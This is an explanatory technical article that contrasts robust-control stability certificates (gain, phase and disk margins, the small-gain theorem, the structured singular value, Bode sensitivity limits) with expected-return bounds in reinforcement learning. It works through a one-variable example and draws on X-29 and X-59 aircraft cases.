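# Stability margins and expected-return bounds as safety guarantees for controllers

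## What is a safety guarantee for a controller?

A controller is a rule that turns measurements of a machine into commands for it. An autopilot, for example, turns readings of an aircraft's attitude into movements of its control surfaces. A safety guarantee for a controller is a mathematical proof that the machine will behave in some stated way under that rule, as long as certain assumptions hold. Two fields supply such proofs. In robust control, a branch of engineering, the typical theorem is that the machine stays stable even if the engineers' model of it is somewhat wrong. In robust reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, the typical theorem is a lower limit on a learned rule's average score. People call both "worst-case" guarantees, although they concern different properties.

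### The loop and its parts

Engineers call the machine being controlled the plant, whether it is an aircraft, a robot arm or a chemical reactor. The plant and the controller act on each other, and together they form the closed loop. A person balancing a stick on an open palm forms a closed loop with it, in which the stick is the plant and the person's eyes, brain and arm are the controller. If the hand stops moving, the stick falls, and it falls faster the further it leans.

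In *Respect the Unstable*, a 1989 lecture on dangerous control systems, Gunter Stein used stick balancing to show that some plants are harder to control than others. Almost anyone can balance a long stick, but a shorter one is harder and a very short one is impossible. If all the weight is at the top, a small lean grows in proportion to e^(pt), where t is time, p is the square root of g/L, g is the acceleration of gravity and L is the stick's length. Shortening the stick raises p, so the lean grows faster, until human reactions cannot keep up.

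Some aircraft behave in the same way. If the lift acts ahead of the centre of gravity, any nose-up movement increases the lift, which pushes the nose up further. Designers sometimes choose this arrangement because it saves weight and drag at the tail and makes the aircraft quicker to manoeuvre. The X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings, had a p of about 6 per second in some flight conditions, so a small pitch error doubled in roughly an eighth of a second. Stein (2003) compares flying it by hand to balancing a one-foot stick. The foreword to NASA's *Sweeping Forward* (2015), a history of the test programme, describes letters from technical experts who advised against flying the aircraft at all. The X-29 flew because computers continuously moved its control surfaces. Stein warns that if such a controller fails, the pilot must eject to survive.

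The state of a plant is the set of numbers that describe it at a given moment, such as the angle and speed of the stick. A closed loop is stable if the state returns to its operating point after a small disturbance. Stability is a property of the whole loop. The X-29 was unstable on its own, but its computers made it stable, at least for moderate disturbances.

Engineers design a controller from a model of the plant, and the model is always somewhat wrong. Schuster (2023), in *Uncertainty and Robustness for SISO Systems*, calls the difference between the two model/plant mismatch, or model mismatch. Doyle, Francis and Tannenbaum (1990), in the standard textbook *Feedback Control Theory*, say that trusting a design on real hardware will always take a "leap of faith", which good methods can shrink but never remove. They recommend designing for a whole set of plants at once, called the uncertainty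 set. For example, an engineer who does not know the exact damping of a suspension may still know that the coefficient lies between 0.4 and 0.8, and can look for a controller that works across that range.

Reinforcement learning describes the same loop in different words. In a footnote to the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto explain that they use "agent", "environment" and "action" instead of the engineers' terms "controller", "plant" and "control signal" because more readers understand them. The rule that picks actions is the policy. After each action the agent receives a number called the reward, and the return is the sum of the rewards over a run. Control engineers more often use cost, which is the reward with its sign reversed, so a high return means a low total cost.

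If a task has no natural end, the sum of its rewards may be infinite. The usual fix is to weight the rewards using a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. The next reward counts in full, the one after it is multiplied by γ, the one after that by γ², and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The return also usually varies between runs because of noise or a random starting state, so the theory uses expected return, the average over all possible runs.

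### A plant with one number

One small example is enough to show both kinds of guarantee at work. Let x(t) be the state at step t, say the lean of a stick, and u(t) the push that the controller applies. The plant is

x(t+1) = a x(t) + b u(t), with a = 1.2 and b = 1.

With no push, the state grows by 20% at every step. A lean of 1 becomes 1.2, then 1.44, and after twenty steps about 38. Now let the controller push against the lean in proportion to its size, u(t) = −k x(t), where k is the controller's gain. Putting this into the first equation gives

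x(t+1) = (a − bk) x(t).

The closed loop multiplies the state by a − bk at each step. If that factor lies between −1 and 1, the state shrinks towards zero and the loop is stable; outside that range, the state grows. A gain of k = 0.7 gives 1.2 − 0.7 = 0.5, so the lean halves at every step and is below a thousandth of its starting size after ten steps. Any gain between 0.2 and 2.2 stabilises this plant.

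Suppose next that the engineer knows only that a lies between 1.0 and 1.4. With k = 0.7, the factor then lies between 0.3 and 0.7, so the lean shrinks by at least 30% per step whatever the true value of a. This proves robust stability, which means stability for every plant in the uncertainty set.

The same controller also has a bound on its return. Suppose the reward at each step is −(x² + u²), which penalizes both lean and effort, and the discount factor is γ = 0.9. Starting from x(0) = 1, the return is −1.49/(1 − 0.9 f²), where f is the factor a − bk. For a = 1.2 the return is −1.92, and for a = 1.4, the worst plant in the set, it is −2.67. The return is therefore at least −2.67 for every plant in the set, which is also a worst-case guarantee.

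### Four questions

Doyle and colleagues define robustness in terms of a controller, a set of plants, and a characteristic of the loop that holds for every plant in the set. The definition allows any characteristic, including stability and "the return is at least −2.67", so both theorems can be described in terms of robustness and worst cases. To tell the theorems apart, one has to ask which characteristic each guarantees. It also helps to ask whether that characteristic holds in every run or only on average, and for how long.

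| | Stability proof | Bound on expected return |
|---|---|---|
| For which plants? | Every plant in the uncertainty set | One plant, or every plant in the uncertainty set |
| In all cases or on average? | Every run that starts in the region the proof covers | The average over runs |
| About which property? | The state returns to its operating point and does not grow without limit | The sum of rewards is at least a stated number |
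| Over what time? | For ever, with late steps mattering as much as early ones | A fixed number of steps, or for ever with late steps counting less and less |

Control theory and reinforcement learning can agree completely on the first question. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021), a review written for both fields, describes robust control as the search for one fixed controller that keeps the loop stable under every disturbance within a known bound. The counterpart in reinforcement learning is the robust Markov decision process, where the goal is to find the policy with the lowest cost on the worst plant in a given set, and an engineer could give both methods the same set.

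The second question is easier to miss, because a guarantee can cover the worst plant but only the average run. Suppose the starting lean in the small example is random, with an average square of 1. The expected return is still at least −2.67 on every plant in the set. A run that starts at a lean of 3 has a return of about −24 on the worst plant, nine times the return from a lean of 1, but the bound still holds because milder runs make up for it. The stability proof covers each run individually, so even in this run the lean shrinks by at least 30% per step. Brunke and colleagues rank safety guarantees partly by this criterion. They rank constraints that hold at every step highest, then constraints that hold with a stated probability, and last constraints that a method only encourages through penalties or limits only in expectation.

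Balancing a pole on a cart shows how the two kinds of guarantee differ in property and time span. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives this task a reward of −1 each time the pole falls and 0 otherwise. With discount factor γ, a first fall after K steps contributes −γ^(K−1) to the return. If γ is 0.9, a policy that always drops the pole after a hundred steps has a return of about −0.00003 at the start. A theorem that the return is at least −0.001 for every pole in some set of lengths would be true of this policy, yet at fifty steps a second every one of those poles would fall after two seconds. If γ is 0.999 and the pole is set upright again after each fall, the same policy scores about −9.5, a clearly poor result. A reader therefore has to know γ and the reward to tell what a return bound implies about falling, whereas a stability proof is directly about the pole's motion.

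### Where the two traditions come from

Course notes from the University of Illinois date the modern history of feedback engineering from 1788, when James Watt patented a governor that held a steam engine at nearly constant speed. James Clerk Maxwell published the first theoretical study of governors in 1868, by which time England had more than 75,000 of them. Maxwell asked when a governor is stable, and stability has remained central to the subject. Doyle and colleagues date a workable mathematics for mismatch between a model and the real system to much later, in the early 1980s.

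Reinforcement learning grew out of a theory of sequential decisions, in which each choice affects both the immediate payoff and later situations. The *Introduction* to Sutton and Barto's textbook defines the problem as the optimal control of a decision process that the learner knows only incompletely. The decision may be a motor voltage or a chess move. In chess, "returns to its operating point" has no meaning, and a score is the natural thing to maximise. A theory meant to cover both cases had good reason to express every objective through the reward.

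That history shows in how the two fields state their aims. In *Learning and Control*, a lecture at MIT, Donti (2023) says that control aims at stability and performance, while reinforcement learning aims at performance, which "may include stability". Donti also notes that the standard cost function in control weighs present and future equally, while the discounted reward in reinforcement learning gives the future less weight. According to Donti, learned policies tend to perform better on average but can fail catastrophically, while classical controllers give up some average performance by making simplifying assumptions that allow proofs. Those assumptions may be wrong, in which case the proof does not apply to the real plant.

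### From the simulator to the robot

The distinction matters in practice because engineers now train many robot policies in simulation, where falls do no damage and thousands of copies can train at once. In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) survey what changes when such a policy moves to a physical machine. Real joints flex and have play in them. Battery voltage drops under load, which lowers the torque the motors can deliver, and most simulators don't model the battery. Training can make matters worse because it favours any behaviour that scores well, including behaviour that works only because of an error in the simulator. They warn that successful transfer "is not guaranteed and can even be dangerous" to the robot and to people nearby.

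Aljalbout and colleagues separate two quantities that robotics papers often conflate. The reality gap is the difference between the simulated world and the real one, which extends model mismatch to include sensors. The performance gap is the difference between a given policy's expected return in simulation and its expected return on hardware. They propose minimising the performance gap, which is sensible because no simulator will ever be exact. But a small performance gap only means that the two expected returns are close. Whether the robot's motion settles after a push has to be checked separately.

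The small example shows that the same error can affect stability and return very differently. Suppose an engineer trains the controller on a simulator with a = 1.2 and keeps k = 0.7, but the hardware has a = 1.6. The factor is now 0.9, so the loop is still stable, but the return falls from −1.92 to −5.5, nearly three times as negative. If the hardware instead has a = 1.8, the factor is 1.1 and the state grows without bound. Both values of a lie outside the set from 1.0 to 1.4, so neither of the earlier guarantees applied, and the engineer could not have predicted either result from the simulator's scores.

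One way to reduce the mismatch between the model and the hardware is to make the hardware behave more like the model. *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (2026) proposes a low-level driver for each joint that makes the real motor respond like the idealised one in the simulator, as long as the motor stays within its speed and force limits. This helps with both kinds of guarantee but does not provide either.

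Researchers who want a stability guarantee for a learned policy generally have to make it an explicit requirement. Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, note that reinforcement learning lacks the closed-loop stability guarantees that control methods offer. Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko (2026), in *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees*, similarly note that however well neural-network policies perform in tests, nothing in the method ensures that the system will reach its goal region and stay there. For a four-legged robot, *ContractionPPO* (2026) requires the policy to maximise expected reward and, separately, the closed loop to satisfy a contraction condition, which means that trajectories from different starting points draw together at a guaranteed exponential rate.

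## What does a stability margin certify?

A stability margin measures how far the real plant can differ from the model before the closed loop becomes unstable. For the one-number plant of the previous section, with k = 0.7, the loop is stable as long as a − 0.7b lies between −1 and 1. If b = 1 is correct, a can be anywhere between −0.3 and 1.7, which is why the hardware with a = 1.6 still settled and the hardware with a = 1.8 did not. If a = 1.2 is correct, b can be anywhere between about 0.29 and 3.14, so the lean would still die out if the push arrived at a third of its intended strength or at three times that strength.

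Real plants are harder to treat this way. Their models have many parameters, and some of what a model leaves out, such as a flexing joint or a delay in the electronics, doesn't correspond to any of them. Engineers therefore usually state margins in terms of frequency.

### Gain and phase margins

A system is linear if doubling the input doubles the output and if the response to two inputs together is the sum of the separate responses. It is time-invariant if its behaviour does not change over time. When a sine wave enters a stable linear time-invariant system, the output eventually settles into a sine wave of the same frequency, and only its size and timing can differ. The ratio of output size to input size is the gain at that frequency. The shift in timing is the phase, measured as an angle, with 360 degrees to a full cycle. A delay in the loop causes phase lag, which grows with frequency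 because the same delay takes up more of a shorter cycle.

Suppose we cut the loop at one point and send a sine wave once around it, through the controller and the plant. The loop response L describes how the wave changes. It is a complex number whose length is the gain and whose angle is the phase. The controller pushes against what it measures, which flips the wave's sign, so a wave that L multiplies by exactly −1 comes back unchanged. The wave can then continue with no input, and the loop is at the edge of instability. Margins measure how far L is from −1.

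*An Introduction to Disk Margins* (Seiler, Packard and Gahinet, 2020) defines the classical margins by multiplying L by an error factor. A positive real factor changes only the gain, and the gain margins are the smallest and largest factors between which the loop stays stable. If the factor only rotates L, the phase margin is the largest angle L can rotate before the loop becomes unstable.

In the running example, L = 0.7/(e^(iω) − 1.2), where ω is the frequency in radians per step. The gain margins are 0.29 and 3.14, the same as the limits on b, because b multiplies the whole loop. The phase margin is 56 degrees. The loop stays stable with one extra step of delay between measurement and push, but not with two.

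### Changing both at once

Each classical margin allows for only one kind of error, but real plants differ from their models in gain and phase at the same time. Seiler and colleagues compare measurements from many hard disk drives with the simple model that engineers use for design. The measurements agree with the model at low frequencies but differ from it in both gain and phase at higher ones.

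A combined change in gain and phase can destabilize a loop that would tolerate either change alone. For example, the loop with L(s) = 25/(s³ + 10s² + 10s + 10), where s = iω, stays stable until its gain alone rises by a factor of 3.6 or its phase alone lags by 29 degrees. But a 23% increase in gain combined with a 23-degree lag makes it unstable.

A better summary is the shortest distance between L and −1 over all frequencies, which also measures performance. Feedback multiplies a disturbance at the plant's output by the sensitivity S = 1/(1 + L). The magnitude of 1 + L is the distance from L to −1, so S is large wherever L comes close to −1. The peak sensitivity M is the largest magnitude of S at any frequency, so the shortest distance is 1/M.

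A peak sensitivity implies minimum values for both classical margins. Grauer, in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, gives the inequalities:

upper gain margin ≥ M/(M − 1)

lower gain margin ≤ M/(M + 1)

phase margin ≥ 2 arcsin(1/(2M))

The three inequalities follow from geometry. The curve that L traces in the complex plane as the frequency changes never enters the disk of radius 1/M around −1. A change of gain alone can cause instability only by moving a point of the curve along the negative real axis to −1. Every such point starts at least 1/M from −1, which gives the two gain inequalities. A change of phase alone has to rotate a point of the curve around the unit circle to −1. That point also starts at least 1/M away in a straight line, which gives the angle in the third inequality.

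In the running example, the peak sensitivity is 2.2/1.5, or about 1.47, and it occurs for disturbances that change sign at every step. The inequalities guarantee an upper gain margin of at least 3.14, a lower gain margin of at most 0.59, and a phase margin of at least 40 degrees. The true values are 3.14, 0.29 and 56 degrees, so the first guarantee is exact and the other two are conservative.

Gain and phase margins do not guarantee a minimum distance between the Nyquist curve and −1. The gain margins depend only on where the curve crosses the negative real axis, and the phase margin only on where it crosses the unit circle. Between those crossings the curve can pass arbitrarily close to −1. Seiler and colleagues construct a loop with gain margins of 0.2 and 2.1 and a phase margin of 45 degrees, which would meet the usual rule of thumb for aircraft. The curve's closest distance to −1, calculated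 from their coefficients, is about 0.12, so the peak sensitivity is above 8. A 10% gain increase combined with a 5-degree lag brings this loop to the edge of instability.

Such loops were not much of a concern when engineers shaped controllers by hand on graph paper, because those controllers were too simple to produce them. Seiler and colleagues warn that automated design over a rich class of controllers can produce such loops. An optimiser may improve both classical margins while making the loop more fragile to combined errors.

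The disk margin deals with combined errors directly. In its symmetric form, the error factor is

f = (1 + δ/2)/(1 − δ/2),

where δ is any complex number smaller in size than α. For a moderate α these factors fill a disk around 1 that includes pure gain changes, pure phase changes and mixtures of the two. The disk margin is the largest α for which the loop is stable with every factor in the disk, and it equals 1 divided by the peak size of S − 1/2. For the running example it is 1.03. That covers any gain change between 0.32 and 3.14, any phase change up to 55 degrees, and all the combinations inside the disk. A different choice of disk gives a margin of exactly 1/M, so peak sensitivity is itself a kind of disk margin.

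### The small-gain theorem

All these margins describe an error that multiplies the whole loop. A more general method treats the error as a separate system, connected to the loop that the engineer designed. Suppose that the true value of a in the running example is 1.2 + δ. The closed loop is then

x(t+1) = 0.5 x(t) + d(t), with d(t) = δ x(t).

The left-hand equation describes the designed loop with a disturbance d acting on it. The right-hand equation describes the model error, which takes in the state and produces d. The output of each is the input to the other, so stability depends on whether the signals passing between them die out.

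To answer this question, we need to measure how much each part amplifies a signal. The energy norm of a signal is the square root of the sum of its squared values over all time. The H-infinity norm of a stable linear system is the largest factor by which it can amplify the energy norm of any input. This factor equals the system's peak gain across all frequencies. Lecture notes from KTH (2010), the technical university in Stockholm, prove this using Parseval's theorem, by which a signal's energy is the sum of the energies of its frequency components. The system multiplies each component by its gain at that frequency, so it cannot amplify the whole signal by more than the peak gain. A sine wave that is long enough and close enough to the peak frequency is amplified by nearly that much.

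The H-infinity norm of the designed loop above is 2. The worst disturbance is a steady one, and a constant push of 1 makes the state settle at 2, since 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2. A push that alternates between 1 and −1 makes the state settle into swings between 2/3 and −2/3. A single kick of 1 produces the states 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, whose energy norm is about 1.15.

The small-gain theorem says that if two systems each have a finite gain, and the product of their gains is less than 1, then the loop they form also has a finite gain. George Zames derived the theorem in 1966, and *Input–Output Stability* (Teel, Georgiou and colleagues, 2011) states it in this general form, which does not require either system to be linear. The reasoning resembles summing a geometric series. If each trip around the loop multiplies a signal by at most r, and r is less than 1, the total over all trips is at most 1 + r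 + r² + … = 1/(1 − r) times the original.

In the running example, the designed loop has a gain of 2 and the error has a gain of |δ|. The theorem therefore guarantees stability if 2|δ| < 1, which means any error in a smaller than 0.5. The error can also change over time. Even if a jumped between 0.8 and 1.6 at every step, in the worst possible order, the state would still decay to zero. The series also bounds the gain from an outside disturbance to the state, which is at most 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10 for errors of up to 0.4.

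This generality makes the theorem conservative, because it uses the size of an error and ignores its direction. It guarantees stability for values of a from 0.7 to 1.7, although the loop is stable for constant values down to −0.3. For b, the guaranteed range is 0.29 to 1.71, while the true upper limit is 3.14. A loop that fails the small-gain test may therefore still be stable.

However, the test cannot be improved if the engineer knows only the error's size. *The Complex Structured Singular Value* (Packard and Doyle, 1993) gives both directions of the theorem for linear time-invariant systems. If the designed loop has an H-infinity norm of γ, it is stable with every stable linear error whose norm is below 1/γ, and it loses stability with some error of norm 1/γ. In the running example that error is δ = +0.5, which makes the closed-loop factor exactly 1, so a lean never shrinks.

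### Two robust loops that fail together

Many plants have several control signals, and an engineer can test each channel's margins while assuming the others work perfectly. In 1978 John Doyle published an example, now standard in textbooks, showing that this can be misleading.

The plant is a cylinder spinning about its own axis, a simplified satellite. MathWorks' *MIMO Stability Margins for Spinning Satellite* sets out the task: control the body's rotation rates p and q about the two axes at right angles to the spin, using a torque about each. Because of the spin, rotation about one axis affects rotation about the other:

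dp/dt = 10q + u₁

dq/dt = −10p + u₂

The controller applies the torques u₁ = −p − 10q and u₂ = −q + 10p. The terms with a 10 cancel the coupling, leaving dp/dt = −p and dq/dt = −q. Both rates decay smoothly and independently.

The two channels look extremely robust when tested one at a time. Seiler and colleagues find that each has an infinite upper gain margin, a lower gain margin of zero and a phase margin of 90 degrees. The disk margin of a single channel also shows no weakness, since one channel tolerates any combination of gain and phase error whose complex factor has a positive real part.

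But suppose that the first torque arrives at 0.9 times its intended strength and the second at 1.1 times. The loop is then unstable. To see why, let the actual torques be (1 + e₁) and (1 + e₂) times the commanded ones. The equations become

dp/dt = −(1 + e₁)p − 10e₁q

dq/dt = 10e₂p − (1 + e₂)q

and, as long as neither torque changes sign, the motion is stable exactly when

(1 + e₁)(1 + e₂) + 100e₁e₂ > 0.

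If only one torque is wrong, the second term is zero and the condition holds however large that error becomes. With e₁ = −0.1 and e₂ = 0.1, the left side is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, so the condition fails. The controller cancels a coupling of strength 10 with an equal and opposite torque, so a 10% error leaves a coupling of strength 1, about as strong as the damping. When the errors have opposite signs, each rate increases the other. The motion grows very slowly with 10% errors, but with 20% errors it eventually doubles about every 0.7 seconds, if the model's time unit is one second.

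If the errors have the same sign, the loop stays stable, so an engineer who raised both gains together and then lowered both together would find nothing wrong. Seiler and colleagues calculate that when the gains can vary independently, the loop is safe only if each stays between 0.905 and 1.105 times its intended value. If the two measurements can also have errors, the tolerance falls to about 5%.

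### The structured singular value

The small-gain theorem accounts for this failure because it can treat both torque errors as one system with two inputs and two outputs. But it can be too conservative, because it allows for every error of a given size, including errors that could not occur in the actual plant. For instance, it allows for a fault in one motor leaking into another motor's signal even if the two share no wiring.

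Doyle's remedy was to describe the error's structure as well as its size. He put everything known about the closed loop into one system M, and the errors into a matrix Δ with a fixed pattern of zeros. Packard and Doyle use a mass on a spring with a damper as an example. If the mass, damping and stiffness are each uncertain, Δ has three entries on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Some entries may be blocks instead of single numbers, for example where an engineer knows little about a component beyond a limit on its gain.

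At each frequency M is a matrix of complex numbers. The loop is at the edge of instability when some signal can circulate through M and Δ and sustain itself, which happens when the determinant of I − MΔ is zero, where I is the identity matrix. The structured singular value is

μ(M) = 1 / (size of the smallest Δ with the given structure for which det(I − MΔ) = 0),

and it is zero if no such Δ exists. The size of Δ here is its largest singular value, the most by which it can amplify any vector. A large μ means that a small error of the permitted kind can destabilise the loop. For the spinning body with errors in its two torques, the peak value of μ over all frequencies is √101, or about 10.05, so the smallest destabilising error is about 0.0995.

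The spinning body shows why engineers need to consider all channels together. A different matrix shows why they also need the structure. Let

M = [0, 10; 0.1, 0]

where the semicolon separates the rows. If Δ is diagonal with entries δ₁ and δ₂, the determinant is 1 − δ₁δ₂. It cannot be zero unless at least one entry has size 1 or more, so μ = 1. If Δ can be any matrix, an error of size 0.1 is enough, since it can feed the large output of one channel straight back into the same path. A test that ignores the structure would therefore report a tenth of the true margin.

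Burken (1992) warns in *Flight-Determined Stability Analysis of Multiple-Input-Multiple-Output Control Systems* that this excess of caution may lead a designer who uses the unstructured test to reject a robust controller. Burken worked on the X-29, whose roll and yaw controls used ailerons and rudder together. He used flight data to calculate how close that control system was to instability with all its channels varying together. He repeated the measurement with one feedback gain set to 80, 100 and 120% of its normal value, and concluded that the method was a valid measure of robustness.

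### Robust stability and robust performance

Robust stability only rules out divergence, so it can still leave very poor behaviour. In the running example, the small-gain theorem guarantees stability for every a between 0.7 and 1.7, but the loop changes a great deal as a approaches the upper end:

| Value of a | Closed-loop factor | Steps for a lean to halve | Largest gain from disturbance to state |
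|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 1.4 | 0.7 | 2 | 3.3 |
| 1.6 | 0.9 | 7 | 10 |
| 1.69 | 0.99 | 69 | 100 |

All four loops are stable, but in the last one a steady push of 1 eventually produces a lean of 100, which would usually count as a failure on a real machine. Robust performance is a stronger property. It requires every plant in the set to be stable and to keep the gain from disturbance to state, or to some other signal of interest, below a stated number.

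Engineers can test for it with the same mathematics. By the two-way form of the small-gain theorem, a stable linear loop has a gain below g exactly when no linear error of size up to 1/g, connected from its output back to its input, can destabilise it. An engineer can therefore replace the performance requirement with a fictitious error and check whether the loop is stable with the real and fictitious errors together. Packard and Doyle prove, in what they call the main loop theorem, that this works for any number of error blocks.

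In the running example, let δ be the real error in a, and let η be a fictitious error that represents the performance requirement. The closed-loop factor becomes 0.5 + δ + η. If both errors can be as large as r, the loop is stable as long as 0.5 + 2r < 1, so r must be less than 0.25. The peak μ for the combined test is therefore 4, and for every error in a smaller than 0.25, the gain from disturbance to state stays below 4. For stability alone, the peak μ is 2 and the loop tolerates errors of up to 0.5, so adding the performance requirement halves the set of plants that the guarantee covers.

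The energy gain in this guarantee limits only the total response to a disturbance of limited total energy. An engineer who needs the state never to exceed a certain value has to specify and prove that limit separately.

### What engineers can compute

One can find μ by hand for a small example, but computing it exactly is generally impractical. *Matrix Nearness Problems Revisited* (2026) cites proofs from the 1990s that computing μ is NP-hard. Roughly, this means that the running time of every known exact method grows very quickly with the number of uncertain elements. Engineers therefore compute upper and lower bounds on μ instead.

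The upper bound comes from rescaling the signals, much like changing their units. In the two-by-two example above, the largest singular value of M is 10, because one entry is 10 and the other is 0.1. If the engineer measures one of the signals in units ten times larger, both entries become 1, and the largest singular value falls to 1. The rescaling does not change μ, because a diagonal error is the same in any units. The upper bound on μ is the lowest value that the largest singular value can reach through such rescaling. Finding it is a convex optimisation problem, which computers solve reliably. The lower bound comes from searching for a destabilising error. Any error the search finds does destabilise the system, though a smaller one may exist.

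If the peak of the upper bound is 2, the loop is stable for all errors of the stated structure smaller than 0.5. If the lower bound at some frequency is 1.8, a specific error of size 0.56 destabilises the loop. The bounds don't settle whether an error between 0.5 and 0.56 can also destabilise it. Only the upper bound can support a certificate, but the lower bound shows how conservative the certificate may be and gives the engineer a destabilising error to test in a detailed simulation.

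Packard and Doyle report that the upper and lower bounds on μ usually agreed within a few per cent in early engineering use. The upper bound equals μ when the errors consist of at most three separate full blocks of complex numbers. *Five-Full-Block Structured Singular Values of Real Matrices Equal Their Upper Bounds* (2020) extends this to five blocks if M is real. When some errors are real numbers, such as an unknown mass, Packard and Doyle found that the bounds were too far apart for engineering purposes in a significant number of cases. If every error is a real number, μ can jump when the model changes by a tiny amount, which makes it a doubtful measure of safety. Including some unmodelled dynamics, which nearly every physical plant has, normally removes the jumps.

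Checking only some frequencies introduces another approximation. In practice, engineers evaluate the upper bound on a grid of frequencies, according to the documentation of *dkpy* (2025), a robust control package. A narrow peak, such as one caused by a lightly damped vibration, could fall between two grid points. A grid check proves the condition only at the grid points, and a full proof needs an argument that covers the frequencies between them.

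The theorem about μ covers only linear errors that do not change over time. Plants with several state variables can be stable for every fixed value of a parameter and still become unstable when the parameter keeps changing, so passing a μ test does not guarantee stability for an aircraft whose mass or speed varies quickly in flight. Packard and Doyle describe a stricter test that guarantees stability even for nonlinear and time-varying errors of the same size and structure. It uses the upper bound on μ with one rescaling for all frequencies instead of a new one at each. Fewer controllers pass this test, but it is easier to compute than μ itself.

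### The certificate in one sentence

The calculation assumes that the plant behaves like a linear time-invariant model with an error attached, at least in the range of motion that matters, and that the true error has the stated structure and size. The engineer has to show separately that both assumptions hold. The calculation starts from a closed loop that is stable when the error is zero, and shows that the peak of μ over all frequencies is below 1/β, where β is the size of the largest error in the set.

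A robust stability certificate proves that the closed loop with this controller is stable if the real plant is the linear time-invariant model connected to some stable, linear, time-invariant error that has the stated structure and an H-infinity norm of at most β.

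## What can still go wrong when the stability margins are met?

An aircraft can meet its stability margins and still crash, because the margins describe small motions of a linear model. Military specifications typically require a phase margin of 45 degrees and a gain margin of 6 decibels each way, so the loop must stay stable if its gain doubles or halves. On some unstable aircraft, these margins are very hard to reach with any controller.

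### The price of a margin

Feedback that suppresses disturbances at some frequencies amplifies them at others. In the running example with k = 0.7, the loop shrinks a steady disturbance at the plant's output to 0.4 times its size but amplifies one that changes sign at every step by a factor of 1.47. Raising k to 1.1 shrinks the steady disturbance further, to 0.22 times its size, but doubles the alternating one. For every gain that stabilises this plant, the average of ln |S| over all frequencies is exactly ln 1.2, where S is the sensitivity and 1.2 is the plant's own growth factor. The peak of |S| therefore cannot fall below 1.2. A gain of about 0.37 reaches that minimum, but it amplifies disturbances at every frequency by 20%.

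The continuous-time version of this rule is the Bode sensitivity integral. Grauer gives it for a loop whose gain falls off fast enough at high frequencies:

∫₀^∞ ln |S(iω)| dω = π × (sum of the real parts of the unstable poles)

The real part of an unstable pole is the rate at which a motion of the uncontrolled plant grows. For the X-29, it is 6 per second. If the plant and controller are both stable on their own, the logarithm of the sensitivity integrates to zero over all frequencies, so improvement in one frequency range exactly offsets deterioration in another. If the plant is unstable, the deterioration always exceeds the improvement. Stein (2003) compares the designer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt but never get rid of it.

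According to Stein, no hardware behaves predictably enough at high frequencies for a designer to spread the amplification over an endless range of them until it hardly matters, though this is possible in theory. He calls the highest frequency at which the loop still follows its design the available bandwidth, and argues that nearly all the tradeoff between attenuation at some frequencies and amplification at others has to happen below it.

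His estimate for the X-29 assumes an economical shape for S. It rises in proportion to frequency up to Ω₁, the limit of good performance, stays flat at its peak M up to the available bandwidth Ωₐ, and equals 1 above that. Putting this shape into the integral gives Ωₐ ln M − Ω₁ = πp, and therefore

M = exp((πp + Ω₁)/Ωₐ).

With p = 6, Ω₁ = 3 and Ωₐ = 40, all in radians per second, M is 1.73, which Stein rounds to about 1.75. A peak of that size guarantees only 33 degrees of phase margin, and an explicit loop of roughly this shape that Stein worked out had 35. Guaranteeing 45 degrees would require a peak of 1.31 or less. Even setting Ω₁ to zero, which gives up good performance altogether, would only lower M to 1.60.

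Several design teams used automated optimisation tools on the X-29 and argued for years over what one team or another was doing wrong. None of them found an acceptable controller, and the aircraft flew only because it received special relief from the specification. Stein argues that this short calculation would have settled the argument at the start.

Grauer, at NASA, later checked the estimate against detailed linear models of the X-29. The integral held to every decimal place he reports. The figure of 40 radians per second for the available bandwidth was also reasonable, but not for the reasons Stein gave, which were bending of the fuselage and the sampling rate of the flight computer. NASA's documents put the first bending motions at about 70 radians per second, and the computer was fast enough. The limit came mainly from the actuators, which respond more and more weakly above about 20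 radians per second, and from how the control law worked with them. In one model, the available bandwidth was about 25 radians per second with the actuators and the basic control law, fell to 16 once Grauer included the sensor and filters, and rose to 40 with a compensator that advances the phase. The available bandwidth therefore depends partly on the controller, whereas Stein had treated it as a fixed property of the hardware.

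The table sets Stein's formula, with Ω₁ = 3 and Ωₐ = 40, beside Grauer's results for the X-29's main digital controller.

| Flight condition | Unstable pole (rad/s) | Peak sensitivity from the formula | Peak sensitivity in the model | Largest tolerable rise in gain | Phase margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing approach | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 4.7 times | 49° |
| Mach 0.7 at 20,000 ft | 2.9 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.5 times | 45° |
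| Mach 0.9 at 8,000 ft | 5.1 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 1.8 times | 35° |

The trend matches Stein's description, and at Mach 0.9 the X-29 falls short of both military figures. But the formula overstates the aircraft's robustness.

Grauer then studied the X-59, which NASA is developing for quiet supersonic flight. At worst it is about half as unstable as the X-29, with a pole of 3.1. Its structure also starts to bend at about half the frequency, near 33 radians per second, which rules out the simple phase advance that had helped the X-29. Grauer guessed the available bandwidth from the hardware, and the formula was again too optimistic compared with 203 linear models. The high peaks in those models made the aircraft look worse than it was, because a peak gives only a lower bound on the margins. The gain and phase margins that Grauer computed directly were acceptable, although the programme had set requirements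 below the usual military ones.

Grauer concludes that the estimate explains why a design is hard but is too imprecise to set limits for one. The integral is exact, but the shape of S is assumed, and the estimate depends exponentially on Ωₐ, which is a guess. For design work he prefers to analyze linear models directly and back this up with Monte Carlo simulation, which runs the loop many times with randomly chosen errors.

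### When the actuator runs out

In a linear model, the actuator delivers whatever push the controller commands. Suppose that in the running example the push can't exceed 1 in either direction. From a lean of 4, the plant's own growth increases the lean to 4.8 and the full push reduces it to 3.8, so the lean shrinks overall. From a lean of 6, growth increases it to 7.2 and the full push reduces it only to 6.2, so the lean grows. Beyond a lean of 5, no controller can bring the state back.

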